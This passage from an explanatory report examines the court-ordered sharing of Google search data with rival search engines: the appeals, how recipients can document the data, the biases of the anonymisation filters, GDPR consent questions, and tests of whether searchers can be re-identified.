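The licence or the committee's security standards could still add a time limit in the United States. A company that receives both datasets would have good reason to keep them apart, since a use that the American licence allows might breach the European one. The datasets won't be separated by region, because recipients can use the American data for users outside the United States. Google wanted to prevent this, but the judge removed the restriction because many search engines run one system worldwide.

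### The stay request and the appeals

In January 2026, Google asked the judge to suspend the data-sharing duty during its appeal. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that Google argued it couldn't recover trade secrets once competitors had them. Google also sought to delay supplying search results and advertisements, but said it would comply with the rest of the judgment.

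On 7 May the judge refused Google's request for a stay without prejudice, so Google can ask again. *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (MLex, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm, because sharing was still months away. *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026) adds that Google may try again once a competitor is lined up for access. A new request could therefore come just before Google first shares data.

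Both sides have appealed to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Google is challenging both the liability finding and the remedies. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its position that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". If Google wins on liability, the data-sharing duty loses its legal basis. The government's cross-appeal seeks the ban on payments for distribution that the judge rejected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) also defends the data sharing and the inclusion of generative AI products. Other companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, DuckDuckGo and Apple, have filed briefs too.

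Meanwhile, the parties are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the remedies. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google has accused the enforcers of demanding measures that go beyond what the judge intended. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its brief on 21 October.

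## What can a recipient truthfully document about data it did not collect?

A recipient can count the records it receives, list the fields and find the longest query, but it must rely on Google's account of most of what happened before the files arrived. Honest documentation would separate what the recipient has checked from what Google has told it, but the standard templates do little to encourage this.

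### Datasheets and metadata formats

The best-known template is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues posted in 2018 and published in final form in 2021. The idea comes from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. The template's questions cover why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it.

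Gebru and colleagues wrote these questions mainly for a dataset's creator, who can answer them while building the dataset. Google is the creator of the search data, but the company receiving the data needs the datasheet most.

Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts similar information into machine-readable form. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, licence and files, and describes each field in the records. Software can then load the data automatically or flag a missing entry. *CroissantMiner* (2026) presents a tool that extracts and validates such metadata. But a validator can generally check only whether an entry is present and well formed, not whether it is true.

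Many documentation entries are missing or wrong. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research collaboration, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins. Hosting sites had omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases, and more than half of the licence labels were wrong. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites the omission figure among earlier evidence.

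Newer audits suggest documentation is still poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined all 1.92 million models then on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets, and found that only 7.1% declared their training datasets in their metadata. In a sample of 3,338 datasets, 96.5% had no licence file and 34.7% had no README, the file that normally introduces a dataset.

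*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found dataset information for 39% of a smaller set of about 98,000 models, and licence information for 73%. Dataset information was available for 65% of the models that cited a research paper, against 35% of those that didn't. The two studies measured different sets of models, so the gap between 7% and 39% doesn't show a trend. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that a label may still be wrong, since publishers write their own.

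These audits covered openly shared datasets, which often pass through many intermediaries. Google's search data will come from one supplier under one contract, so the licence, which was the weak point in the audits, should be the easiest entry to get right. Recipients will find it harder to document how the data was collected and cleaned.

### What the law requires

A ranking model trained on Google's data would probably escape the main laws that require developers to describe their training data.

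Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's July 2025 template divides that content by source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, data from the company's own users, and synthetic data. The template often requires only a general description of private third-party data.

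A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The rough test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the model used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations in training and can generate language, images or video. A ranking model produces scores, so it wouldn't normally qualify. The language model behind a chatbot often would, but the European decision forbids training it on the search data. If recipients obey that rule, the European data should never appear in these public summaries.

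The American data could appear in them if a company trains its chatbot's language model on that data, which the US judgment probably allows, and then offers the model in Europe.

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems must keep track of where the data came from, how they were collected and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the intended use. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses. Web search isn't on the list, so the rules don't cover an ordinary ranking model. If they did, a recipient would struggle to show that its data were representative, because only Google can compare the shared records with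 the full log.

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the datasets contain personal information. The law covers data used to train a generative "system or service". A ranking model generates no content by itself, but someone could argue that a chatbot with web search is a single system that includes its ranking model. The developer would then have to include the search data in its summary.

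All these duties fall on the company that develops the model, and none requires Google to write a datasheet for the data it supplies. The recipient's other source of information is the data-sharing order, which requires Google to report some figures about its filters.

### A datasheet for the European search data

The table gives the answers a small European search engine could truthfully write in a datasheet if it got access in 2027. These answers are inferred from the published rules, so the real files could differ.

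| Question | Truthful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the dataset exist? | Google logged searches to run and improve its own service, and prepared this version to comply with the DMA | Public decision; Google's word for the original purpose |
| What is a record? | One search, with the results shown, their positions and the user's interactions | First-hand for the format; Google's word that a person searched |
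| How many records are there? | A count for each daily batch | First-hand |
| When did the searches happen? | On the stated date, at least seven days before delivery | Google's word for the date; first-hand for the delivery |
| Who searched? | Someone in a region or country, using a type of device and probably a certain language | Google's word; Google infers the language |
| Is it a complete set? | No, it is what remained after Google's filters | Public decision; Google's word for how much is missing |
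| What did the supplier delete? | Account, IP address, exact time, access point, input format, signed-in status, addresses of advertisements | First-hand that the fields are absent; contents unknown |
| How did the supplier clean it? | It removed traffic that its own systems judged invalid | Google's word |
| Does it contain personal data? | Yes, about people named in queries and results | First-hand |
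| Did the people who searched agree? | The recipient had no contact with them | Google's word |
| What uses are allowed? | Improving search, but not training general-purpose models | First-hand, from the contract |
| How long can the recipient keep it? | 13 months at most | First-hand, from the contract |

A recipient or auditor can open the file and verify that the deleted fields are absent. The Wolters Kluwer commentary describes this as an advantage of removing a field completely. If Google had only made the timestamps coarser, the recipient and auditor would have to trust that it had done so correctly.

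The recipient can't document what those fields would have shown. For the chess player in Cork who searched for "grand prix attack", it can't record the time of day, which matters little for chess but a lot for a query like "pharmacy open". If a record contains an odd phrase, the recipient can't tell whether it came from a typing error or a speech recognition error. It also can't tell whether the player was signed in. Google may adapt results to what it knows about a signed-in user, so the recipient could see a different ranking without knowing why it differed.

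The data on advertisements show why a datasheet should rely on the files where it can. Ted wrote that the final design excludes all sponsored results, while the European Commission says that Google removes their web addresses. PPC Land noticed the conflict in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* but couldn't resolve it. The outlet's later account of the full decision supports the Commission's version, and a recipient can settle the question by looking at a few records.

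A datasheet that describes the data as "anonymised" should also say that the term covers only the people who searched. Without that qualification, an engineer could treat the files as free of personal data. EU data protection law still applies in full to anyone else the data identify, as the chair of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, wrote to the Commission in May (Talus, 2026). Talus also wrote that Google and the recipient would be separate controllers, each responsible for its own handling of the data.

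### Which searches are missing

A datasheet's most important warning should be that Google's filters remove long queries, queries with rare words, and searches by small groups of users, rather than a random sample of searches. The data may therefore lack most searches of one kind even if only a modest share of the total is missing.

The bias against rare words is deliberate, because the allow list is meant to filter out passwords, private names and the like. But it also filters out typing mistakes, which Ted calls unavoidable, and a recipient building a spelling corrector would want those. Google updates the list monthly, so a name first searched for this week may be missing from the first weeks of data, when interest in it is highest. Whenever Google withholds a query, it also withholds the results and clicks, including some rarely visited sites that a smaller engine may never have crawled.

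Small languages probably lose more than large ones, because the threshold of more than 50 users is the same however many speakers a language has. If one signed-in user in 100,000 searches for a word over 13 months, the word passes in a language with 50 million such users, where 500 people searched for it, but fails in a language with one million, where only ten did. Words and place names that several languages share are more likely to pass. Grammar may add to the loss in some languages. Finnish and Estonian nouns take more than a dozen case endings, and because Google splits queries at spaces, each form seems to need more than 50 users of its own.

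The 1,000-user rule for language, location and type of device again affects small languages, because a language with few speakers in a country could appear in the data one day and vanish the next. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) may contain an example. It analyses searches from Ireland and Spain to which Alphabet had applied the Commission's technical measures. In the Irish data, all the queries in several minority languages fell on a single day of the week examined. The three privacy researchers took this as a sign that one traveller or a small party had typed them. If Google applied the rule correctly, these languages more likely reached the threshold on only one day.

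Each language has its own length limit, so that filter shouldn't favour large languages. But the limits are based on queries from 2025, and people's searches are getting longer. In the Irish data, the limit for English was 58 characters. The average length of English queries within that limit rose from 28.4 characters in March 2026 to 29.0 in August.

Sánchez and colleagues couldn't see the withheld queries, so they estimated their number from the shape of what remained. They assumed that the logarithm of query length follows a bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The share of distinct queries longer than a limit *T* is then

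Pr(*L* > *T*) = Φ((*m* − ln *T*) / *s*),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. Their estimates for March to August 2026 work out at *m* ≈ 3.41 and *s* ≈ 0.47. With *T* = 58, this gives Φ(−1.39), or about 8.2%, compared with the 5% that the Commission intended. If the trend continues, they expect between 10 and 12% in 2027 and between 12 and 16% in 2028.

The forecast is less certain than the estimate for 2026 because it extrapolates six months of data from one country over two years, and some of the change could be seasonal. The curve fits the visible queries very well, but nobody outside Google can check it against the longer ones. Still, it is plausible that queries will get longer, because people write more when they address an AI. Google must share the first query of each AI Mode session, and many of those probably exceed the limit. The data a recipient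 gets could therefore poorly represent the searches that most resemble questions to a chatbot.

A developer can often correct a skewed sample by weighting each search by 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the filter kept a search of that kind. If the filter kept one in four, each remaining search would count four times. But Google's filters remove every query over the limit and every query with an unlisted word. Weighting can't correct for these removals, because *p* is zero and the recipient has no examples to weight.

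Testing has the same weakness. A recipient that trains a ranking model on some of the shared data and tests it on the rest won't test it on the missing queries. The model could do well on the test but badly for people who ask long questions in Estonian. The recipient should explain this in the datasheet, and add that the absence of a query doesn't mean nobody searched for it.

### Google's quarterly figures

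According to PPC Land, Google must send recipients quarterly filter reports that give the number of different queries affected and their share of all searches. Google must break these figures down by measure and by detector, a piece of software that looks for a certain kind of personal data. Sánchez and colleagues report that Alphabet's implementation looks for 42 kinds, including names, phone numbers and passport numbers. If the phone-number detector suddenly removed twice as many queries, recipients could see the change and ask why.

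Google must also report how well the detectors performed. Two common measures are recall, the share of real names that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are names. When recall is low, private names get through, and when precision is low, Google withholds harmless searches. For example, a detector might mistake "rose baker" for a person when someone wanted a baker in a town called Rose, and Google would then withhold the query if too few people had searched for that supposed name. Both measures depend heavily on the test text. A detector that does well on tidy sentences may do badly on search queries, which often lack capitals and punctuation.

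PPC Land's account gives no breakdown by language, region or type of device, and without one an average can hide much larger losses in some groups. Suppose that 95% of distinct queries are in large languages and lose 12%, while the other 5% are in small languages and lose half. The overall loss is 0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 50% = 13.9%, which is within the 10 to 20% that the Commission expects from the allow list.

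Some information goes only to the Commission. Google has to tell the Commission what confidence level a detector must reach before Google treats something as personal data, and why it chose that level. Recipients can ask how Google excludes invalid traffic and how this affects the dataset, but Google may leave business secrets out of its answer.

A recipient could try to measure the bias itself. Google must use publicly available detectors, so the recipient could run the same software on its own users' queries. It could also find each language's length limit by looking for the longest query in the data. But the contract forbids recipients from querying the shared data together with any other dataset, so a recipient might breach it by comparing the words in its own log with those in Google's, even if only to check for missing words.

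No outside auditor checks Google's figures either, according to Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo in an interview described in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). Mähl contrasted this with the "pretty stringent auditing requirements" for recipients. DuckDuckGo wants the data and benefits from closer supervision of Google, but the complaint about unequal checks seems fair. Google loses little by withholding too much, and an independent auditor could check the filters using the full log, which no recipient will see.

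The Commission can supervise Google directly. In 2025 it asked for a week of Irish search data with accompanying statistics and found inconsistencies. Alphabet supplied a new dataset in September but, according to the decision, did not resolve the inconsistencies the Commission found in the resubmitted statistics. These could have been honest mistakes. A small search engine, without the Commission's legal powers, would probably find it harder to get consistent figures. Google could sign each daily file to prove that nobody had changed it since, but a signature wouldn't show that the figures were right.

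### Text that nobody typed

Filtering leaves gaps in a dataset, but an alternative that Alphabet proposed in May 2026 would have changed the content of many records. Under this plan, Google would keep its 30-user rule for whole queries. If a query failed, Google would use a language model to find the passing query closest in meaning and share that instead. Each replacement would carry a score for how similar it was to the original.

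In one example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", with a similarity score of 0.97. (Both are places in Dublin.) Despite the high score, the replacement leaves out "bus", which is how the person wanted to travel. Suppose this person skipped a driving route and clicked on a bus timetable. The shared record would show that someone who typed "dundrum to red cow" preferred the timetable, and a ranking model could learn to show bus times to drivers. The recipient would know the score but not the original words, so it couldn't tell what was missing.

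The plan would have replaced the wording of most distinct queries. Alphabet estimated from a week of Irish data that 20 to 30% would keep their original wording. The Commission calculated that this share would fall below 10% over 13 months of data from the whole European Economic Area. Other parts of the plan would have removed 50 to 60% of the web addresses in the results, and the Commission rejected the plan.

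Sánchez and colleagues argue that replacing or generalising parts of a rare query can preserve more than deleting the whole record, which is true for some purposes. A recipient deciding which websites to crawl could learn from the bus timetable's address even if the query were slightly wrong. But a model that learns how people phrase their searches needs their actual words. Even if a datasheet disclosed the replacements accurately, most of the records would still contain text that the user hadn't typed.

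The adopted method has a milder version of the same problem, because some records keep only Google's correction of what the user typed. The datasheet should therefore describe the query field as text that the user typed or that Google changed. Google must include an identifier for the type of change, so the recipient can at least count the altered records and exclude them when training a model on people's own wording.

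## Did anyone consent, and does anonymisation settle the matter?

Nobody has to ask the people who searched, the people named in their queries, or the publishers whose pages appear in the results for consent, so a recipient can't write in a datasheet that the searchers agreed to the sharing. In Europe, the searchers have to rely on anonymisation, while ordinary privacy law protects the people they searched for. Publishers depend mostly on the instructions they post on their own sites.

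### A duty in place of consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives companies six legal bases for using personal data. One is consent, which people can withdraw at any time. Another is a legal obligation, the natural basis for Google here because Article 6(11) of the DMA requires it to share the data. The GDPR's right to object doesn't cover processing that the law requires, so the student in Ghent who searched for "jaguar" seems to have no legal means of keeping that search out of the shared data.

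Searches can also reveal someone's health, religion or politics, and the GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as the one for substantial public interest. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage of the decision in which the Commission says that opening the search market is such an interest. The US judgment doesn't require users' consent either.

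In a May 2026 survey of 3,045 people in six EU countries, 71% were unaware that EU law might require search engines to share search data with competitors, and 66% expected their search history to stay between them and the provider. Respondents split almost evenly on whether sharing anonymised data was acceptable, while 51% wanted to be able to opt out and 41% wanted to give active consent. The survey appears in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) by CIPL, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies. People tend to want more control when a survey offers it, so the 51% figure may overstate how many would opt out, but the lack of awareness is harder to dismiss.

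The Commission relies on anonymisation to make the lack of consent acceptable. If nobody can tell who typed a query, sharing it should do that person little harm. But anonymisation also leaves searchers with fewer rights. If the student asked a recipient to delete the "jaguar" search, the recipient couldn't find it, and its contract would forbid it to try.

Searchers may still have a right to know who receives the data. In *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 case about an EU agency that had passed on people's comments without their names, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the duty to tell people about recipients. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so it doesn't matter whether the recipient can identify anyone. By the same reasoning, Google should tell searchers who will receive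 their data. According to d'Entremont and colleagues, Google's website must name the recipients and report when one of them loses access.

### Whose data must be anonymous?

The duty to anonymise in Article 6(11), read alone, could cover everyone whose personal data appear in the files, including people named in queries. The Commission applies it only to the people who searched, because the DMA's preamble refers to "the personal data of end users". According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals*, Google's method discarded so much partly because it aimed to remove all personal data from the query text.

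EDPB chair Talus confirmed in May that the board agrees with the Commission on this point. The two bodies had taken the same view in their October 2025 draft joint guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact.

However, the draft guidelines may expect more protection for other people than the final measures provide. MediaLaws' *Search data, privacy and the limits of heuristics* quotes a passage saying that their personal data should be "at a minimum pseudonymised". Pseudonymisation means replacing identifying details with a code or other substitute, but the final measures leave the name "Kylian Mbappé" readable.

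Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the decision objects that the Commission's reading sets a lower standard than the GDPR's, and that ordinary legislation shouldn't weaken a fundamental right this way. CIPL also warns against two standards for one concept. But the Commission's reading doesn't remove anyone from the GDPR's protection, since the GDPR still covers the people whom Google doesn't have to anonymise. The objection has more force in the dispute over how anonymous the searchers themselves must be.

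### How much can a contract do?

Alphabet argues that the data must meet the GDPR's standard for anonymisation before they leave Google, so that identifying a searcher is practically impossible whoever holds the files. On this view, a contract can't make up for weak anonymisation. PPC Land lists Alphabet's reasons. People who remain identifiable would lose their statutory rights and depend on a contract they aren't party to. If a recipient broke the contract, the data might become personal again, which would leave the data's legal status unclear. Recipients are search engines with their own logs, often from the same people, and Alphabet says that they would inevitably combine these logs with Google's data and that neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect this.

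The Commission replies that contracts and audits only have to deal with the "residual" risk that the technical measures leave. The segregated environment should stop recipients from combining the logs, and a recipient that breaks the contract is liable for any resulting processing of personal data. According to d'Entremont and colleagues, the Commission also says that searchers would have legal remedies after a data breach, because their data would no longer count as anonymised. That largely answers the point about legal status, but a searcher would still have to find out that the breach involved their data.

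*EDPS v SRB* weakens Alphabet's claim that the recipient's circumstances are irrelevant. The Court held that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do to identify people. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026), which appeared before the final decision, relies on this judgment to argue that the assessment should include contracts, access controls and audits. CIPL also accepts that the assessment depends on the actual recipient, though it wants changes to the data themselves to be decisive.

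The EDPB takes a position between Alphabet's and the Commission's. Its guidelines distinguish legal bans, which people usually obey, from contractual bans, which the parties can change or ignore. A contract may add to technical measures but can't replace them. Talus accepted that contractual measures can help here, because the Commission's binding decision obliges Google to impose them, but asked the Commission to make clear that they aren't enough by themselves.

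It is unclear how much of the protection the Commission expects the contracts to provide. According to the April draft, the technical measures reduced the risk to a residual level. Wolters Kluwer notes that the final text dropped this wording and gave the technical measures a "prominent role". But d'Entremont and colleagues quote parts of the Commission's reasoning that still use the older wording.

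The EDPB's support is also limited. Talus wrote that the comments were not a general endorsement, that the same measures might not be enough in other cases, and that national privacy regulators kept their own powers. A privacy regulator could therefore still investigate a recipient that followed the Commission's measures exactly.

### The EDPB's three criteria

The EDPB's guidelines set out three criteria for anonymous data, which Sánchez and colleagues quote:

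- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- **No linkage:** nobody could link a person's record to another record that certainly or very probably concerns the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful inference" from the data, even with the help of other information.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further, in particular whether someone could use an isolated record to single out a person.

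If nobody else in the region searched for "grand prix" and then "grand prix attack" on a computer that day, the Cork chess player's record is isolated. Google deliberately connects the two searches in a mini-session, but this doesn't in itself fail the linkage criterion, because the EDPB uses "record" for all the values known to relate to one person, so the mini-session is a single record. The data would fail if someone could connect the mini-session with the player's other searches or with a record elsewhere. The inference criterion depends on whether someone who knows the player could learn something new from the data, such as an illness.

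Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the Commission's measures meet none of the criteria. d'Entremont and colleagues argue that a unique search should count as a failure of anonymity only if someone could realistically match it to a person, though they find the guidelines ambiguous on this point. The Commission agrees that isolating a person's searches, or even grouping them, isn't enough to identify that person. Each team also tried to identify people in data that Alphabet supplied, and they reached opposite conclusions about the risk.

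The Commission applies its own test, taken from an expert report it hasn't published. The risk is too high if an attacker has a significant chance of finding a chosen person's searches or identifying who made a randomly chosen search. It is also too high if an attacker could identify many people by reasonably simple methods. The test doesn't address inference separately and sets no numerical limit. The lack of a limit matters because the European Economic Area has about 458 million people, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean 458,000 people identified.

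D'Entremont and colleagues think that the Commission relies on an average risk across all searchers, but the EDPB says that a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. Someone with a rare job in a small region could face a much higher risk than the average.

Neither the joint guidelines nor the anonymisation guidelines appear to be final. The European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions* (2026) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the date for adopting the joint guidelines, but Sánchez and colleagues wrote in November that this hadn't happened. The anonymisation guidelines are a consultation draft, which was open for comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final texts could therefore change the standard just as recipients start to receive the data.

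### People named in queries

Each recipient is a controller of these people's data in its own right, because it decides why and how to use the data. In an EDPB example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute. The institute decides what to do with them, so it has to assess for itself whether they are personal data. A search engine that chooses which models to build with Google's data is in a similar position. PPC Land reports that Google may not control a recipient's processing beyond the contract terms in the decision.

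A recipient will probably have to apply the GDPR to the whole dataset. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data counts as personal unless the holder treats the two parts separately. That would be very hard here, because the recipient can't tell from the record whether someone searched for their own name or another person's. A search about an illness might concern the person who typed it, a child or a colleague.

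The recipient also needs its own legal basis. The Commission suggests legitimate interests, which requires the recipient to weigh its reasons for using the data against the rights of the people concerned. The recipient must also consider what those people could reasonably expect. Wünschelbaum argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that legislation shapes these expectations, which would help recipients because the DMA requires the sharing. But the survey suggests that most people don't know what the DMA requires.

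Legitimate interests aren't enough for sensitive data, such as a query that connects a named person with an illness. The Commission mentions the public-interest exception only for Google's sharing, so it is unclear whether recipients can use it too. d'Entremont and colleagues think they may be able to, but find it less convincing to rely on the French regulator's approach to sensitive data that end up in AI training sets by accident.

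Suppose a newspaper reports a lawsuit against a dentist in Cork, and 60 signed-in users search for the dentist by name. The name then goes on the allow list, so recipients can see both the queries that combine it with "lawsuit" and the articles people opened.

The dentist can find the recipients' names on Google's website and write to each of them. A recipient that relies on legitimate interests must consider an objection, and it can easily search the query text for a name. But the dentist first has to suspect that the data exist. The GDPR normally requires a company to notify people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A recipient with billions of records would probably publish a general notice instead.

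Even a successful objection would have limited effect. The recipient would have to work out which queries concern this dentist and not someone else with the same name, and filter every new daily batch, because Google would keep sending the name. Other recipients could keep using it until the dentist wrote to them too. d'Entremont and colleagues point out that the right to object arguably doesn't exist until the data is shared, and by the time the dentist objects, a recipient may already have trained a model on the queries.

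### Publishers

Publishers can opt out of AI training in several ways. Many use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) should not visit. Google also offers a setting, Google-Extended, that keeps a site's pages out of Gemini training without removing them from Google Search. EU copyright law lets publishers reserve the text and data mining rights to their online works if they do so in a machine-readable form.

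None of the published descriptions of the shared data mentions a field for publishers' opt-outs. But neither the American nor the European data include the text of pages, so a recipient has to fetch the text from the publisher's site and can read the publisher's current instructions there, including any opt-out.

An opt-out addressed only to Google doesn't bind anyone else. A publisher that blocked only Google-Extended would have to add instructions for each recipient it also wanted to exclude. Google's public list of European recipients could help, though a company's crawler may not share its name.

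Publishers also can't opt out of the click data. According to PPC Land, many large sites allow only a few crawlers, but nearly all allow Google's because they can't risk disappearing from its results. Rivals will be able to see from the shared data which of these sites' addresses are missing from their own indexes and how often people click on them. A recipient may train a ranking model on those clicks without ever fetching the pages. A publisher's instructions about copying a page don't clearly apply to records of how people reached it, and the published rules don't settle the question. Publishers might still benefit, since the Commission expects stronger rival search engines to send them more visitors.

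### Sharing at the user's request

Other EU rules make data sharing depend on a request. Under Article 6(9) of the DMA, the student in Ghent could ask Google to send their search history to another search engine, free of charge and continuously. Article 6(10) gives businesses access to data about how people use their products on a gatekeeper's platform, but if the data are personal, those people must consent. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets owners of connected products such as cars have the data from those products sent to a company of their choice. That company may use the data only for the purposes it has agreed with the owner.

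These cases can leave a record of who agreed, to what, when and for whose benefit. If the student changes their mind, Google knows which transfer to stop, and the other search engine knows whose data to delete, unless it has another legal reason to keep them. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses unlawful or, by itself, change a model the company has already trained.

Permission doesn't guarantee safety, however. AmCham (2025), commenting for American businesses, complained that the draft joint guidelines demand effective anonymisation for search data but don't support gatekeepers in vetting the companies that users choose under Article 6(9). ICLE, a law and economics think tank, made a similar complaint and warned that the guidelines' approach to Article 6(10) would lead to many more consent requests. Both criticisms have some merit. A person can easily click "agree" and send a complete,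 identifiable search history to a careless company, whereas a company must pass an audit to receive even altered records under Article 6(11).

Relying on consent would also remove much of what rivals need. Suppose that a share *p* of users agree to share their searches, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one copy of a query typed by *n* people gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

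If 5% of users opt in, a query typed by 100 people has a 99.4% chance of appearing in the dataset, but a query typed by one person has only a 5% chance. Since most unique queries come from a single user, the dataset would lose most of them, much as Google's first dataset did.

An opt-out would lose far less if few people used it, and Google could apply it before sharing, while it still knows who made each search. The published measures don't provide for an opt-out. After sharing, Google can't pass on a withdrawal, because the recipient has no identifier for finding that person's records. Google could include a permanent code for each user, but then the recipient could connect all of that user's searches, which the anonymisation has to prevent. A different random number on each record would avoid this only until Google sent a list of one user's numbers for deletion, which would show that all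 those searches came from the same person.

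## Can people be identified in the shared search data?

If each user has a permanent code, the searches listed under it can reveal who they are. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by around 650,000 users, with a code in place of each user's name. Journalists at The New York Times identified one woman from the searches listed under her code.

The journalists identified her by combining searches made under the same pseudonym. PPC Land mentions searches about numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. Many people could have typed any one of these, but the pseudonym showed that one person had typed them all. The landscaper and the development pointed to a neighbourhood, and the surname narrowed the possibilities further. Once the journalists had her name, the pseudonym also linked it to her searches about health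 and dating.

Each pseudonym in AOL's data linked about 30 searches on average. Google's shared data have no pseudonyms, and a mini-session links at most three closely related searches. d'Entremont and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 searches per mini-session in data from the whole European Economic Area for August 2026. An intruder therefore has to work out which mini-sessions came from the same person, or find a single search that reveals who made it. Four teams tried one or both of these approaches in 2026.

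### Alphabet's two-hour claim

Alphabet tested the April draft of the measures on a week of Irish searches. It told Politico that its security team needed less than two hours to link searches to named users, some of them with sensitive details such as a pregnancy. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours* attributes the claim to Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google privacy scientist. The whole exercise took 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts at least two months.

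The Commission objected that Alphabet had assumed an unusually strong intruder, a large group of experts who already knew the dataset, had unlimited computing power and faced none of the safeguards that recipients must put in place. It also objected that the examples were hand-picked worst cases, which didn't meet its test for when the risk is too high. Alphabet hadn't chosen a person in advance and found their searches, shown that a random search was likely to reveal who made it, or identified people in large numbers.

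Alphabet had also looked for searches containing both a name and an exact address. It found about 2,400 in a week of data from the whole European Economic Area, before applying the 50-user rule. The shared data contain roughly 13 billion records a week, so this is about one search in five million. The Commission concluded that such searches are exceedingly rare, and added that some of the addresses might be doctors' offices rather than homes.

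The objection about the intruder's strength is not very convincing, because a recipient could be a large AI company with far more than 15 good engineers. The objection about hand-picked examples is stronger. The Commission also changed several measures in response to weaknesses the testing revealed, and the final version requires groups of at least 1,000 users instead of 50. The two-hour claim is therefore better evidence about the draft than about the rules Google must now follow.

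### Putting one person's searches back together

Two outside experts working for the Commission tested whether an intruder could link a person's separated searches back together. In one experiment, they had a language model group searches that might have come from the same person, focusing on the most sensitive and revealing searches. They read the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many of the model's groups were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly revealed who the person was. A real intruder also wouldn't know which groups were correct.

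In the other experiment, the experts measured how often such grouping succeeded. The success rate in a set of 1,000 searches was as low as 10% for searches on a similar topic, and it was close to random guessing for dissimilar searches. Suppose the Cork player who searched for "grand prix attack" later looked up another chess opening and then a dentist. An intruder would have a small chance of connecting the two chess searches and almost no chance of connecting either with the dentist search. Connections between dissimilar searches are the dangerous kind, because they build the sort of profile that exposed the AOL user.

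Alphabet found a mistake in the experts' report, which gave a success rate of 20% for regrouping very similar searches in a set of 5,000. The correct figure was about 50%, and the experts had meant to refer to a set of 50,000. The Commission called this a clerical error that didn't affect the findings. That is mostly fair, since two nearly identical searches reveal little more than one. But the correct figure shows that intruders can regroup some searches fairly reliably.

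Alphabet also complained that the experts had focused on English and on searches made on the same day. This complaint matters more, because small languages have the smallest groups. But most searches fall into large groups, where it is harder to piece one person's searches back together. In August, 95% of mini-sessions were in groups of at least 25,000.

### Searching for 98,501 people

Between 19 October and 9 November 2026, D'Entremont and colleagues ran a large-scale test that started with known people and looked for their searches, which none of the tests above did. The data, which Google had treated with the final measures, covered searches from March to August in Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Spain.

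The six testers acted as analysts at a rival search engine who wanted to match names to records. They first collected public information about their targets, many of whom had spoken at conferences or competed in races. For each target they had a likely place, a period of up to a week, and details such as employer, education and hobbies. They then used a language model to look for searches that fitted a target's profile. The testers reviewed the model's suggestions at first but later sent them straight to Alphabet, which checked each suggested match against the name on the account behind the search.

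| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
| Suspected match | 1,972 |
| Confirmed by Alphabet | 93 |
| Wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear | 761 |

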